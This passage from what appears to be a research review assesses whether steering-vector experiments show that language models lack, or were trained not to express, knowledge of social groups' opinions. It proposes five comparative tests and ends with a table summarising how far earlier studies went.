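The output scores in the appendix support the claim less than the classifier results do. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the next-token scores 54 to 105 per cent as much as steering itself had, whereas a vector with no effect would have left them unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this change was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector of the same length is nearly perpendicular to the original, so replacing one with the other moves the activations $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as adding a perpendicular vector. If the scores changed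 in proportion to that distance, the ratio would be about 0.71, and the five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Only the lower ratios for Llama suggest an effect beyond distance.

The evidence that most perpendicular directions are harmless is weak, but the logical point doesn't depend on it. If adding a vector makes a model sound conservative, the vector is enough to produce that effect, but the model may not store conservatism along that direction. In step 4, the result supports at most the claim that conservatism is "somewhere in the weights."

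A steering vector's failure is also weak evidence that the model lacks a capability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* links failure to the training pairs. Each pair gives its own difference between activations, and when those differences point in many directions, their average represents none of them well and steers badly. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that the difference vector alone cannot determine whether steering will help or harm the intended behaviour, because the result also depends on interference from other concepts, which the vector does not reveal. A model could therefore represent a group's views well even if researchers cannot extract a usable steering vector for them.

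### Tests that would separate the explanations

A convincing test has to measure fidelity, because large displacement can occur whether the model lacks the capability or was trained not to use it. Five comparisons would help, and either explanation is much stronger if several of them agree.

The most direct test is to apply the same vector to a base model and to the chat model made from it, and also to prompt each in a form it can follow, using examples rather than instructions for the base model. If the prompted base model matches the group's responses, the prompted chat model doesn't, and the vector restores the match in the chat model, then post-training has taught the chat model not to show a capability it still has. If neither model matches with either method, a missing capability is more likely. If the vector works in both models and prompts work in neither, the knowledge is present,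 but something other than post-training keeps it from appearing.

Steering with random vectors of equal size tests whether the vector's content matters. If random vectors, or vectors for the wrong groups, improve the match with survey answers as much as the right vector does, steering has only made the answers more varied. That result gives no evidence that the model knows the group, as one would expect if the capability is missing. If the right vector does better, that suggests the model has stored knowledge about the group, which training may have taught it not to express when prompted.

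Testing step 1 requires the best available prompt. Researchers usually try many layers and coefficients when steering, so the search for a prompt should be equally large and include prompts with life stories and sample texts. If a better prompt does as well as the vector, the model has the capability and the first prompt was weak, which is also evidence against a strong block. If steering still gives more faithful answers after a serious search, that suggests a trained disposition. If both fail, the model may lack the knowledge.

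Comparing steered answers with human answers to held-out questions, from held-out groups, shows whether the gains from steering come from the model or from the tuning. The researcher would choose layers, coefficients and noise on some questions and groups and test on others. If the gains carry over, they must come from the model, which favours a trained disposition as the reason prompting fails. If they vanish, they came from the tuning, and the model may well lack the knowledge. Cao and colleagues designed their demographic add-ons to handle combinations of attributes that were absent from training. Testing on new combinations is weaker than testing on a new group, because the method has already learned from real answers by people with each attribute.

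A small amount of fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that neither prompts nor vectors bring out, provided that the training does not supply it. The first stage of Cao and colleagues' method suggests a way to do this. To keep the survey format separate from the demographic add-ons, they train the model on survey questions paired with random answers, which teach it the format but nothing about anyone's opinions. If such training alone brought a model's answers closer to those of a real group, the model must already have had the knowledge, and a trained disposition would be the natural explanation. If the match improves only with large numbers of the group's own answers, and only on similar questions, the model is probably learning something it lacked. Cao and colleagues' full method can't be used to distinguish these cases, because its second stage trains on real answers throughout.

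The table shows how far the main experiments went. Its rows cover, in order, Kim and colleagues, Gurgurov and colleagues, Tam, Wang and colleagues, Veselovsky and colleagues, Khanuja and colleagues, and Dierking and colleagues. A dash means the researchers describe no such test. Only Dierking and colleagues, who used no vectors, combined a controlled before-and-after comparison with a small amount of fine-tuning. Their results favoured a trained disposition on questions about culture and were less clear on politics. Veselovsky and colleagues come closest among the steering experiments, but one sentence in the prompt did better than their vectors, so their case fails at step 1. All the steered models in the table are small or medium-sized open models.

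| Experiment | Base and chat models | Random vectors | Strong prompt | Held-out answers | Small fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of US lawmakers | – | – | – | – | – |
| English political texts, five languages | – | – | – | – | – |
| Tweets by members of Congress | Single features, in a follow-up | – | – | – | – |
| Demographic vectors (PSII) | – | Random layers | Life story | Human answers, but also used to choose layers | – |
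| Country vectors | Prompts in both, steering in chat only | – | One sentence, better than the vector | Correct answers on new subjects, and for a country left out of the vector | – |
| Country features | – | – | One sentence | – | – |
| One-sided training, no vectors | Before and after the added training | Not applicable | Instruction to take a side | New questions, with survey answers for the political ones | Recognition tuning |
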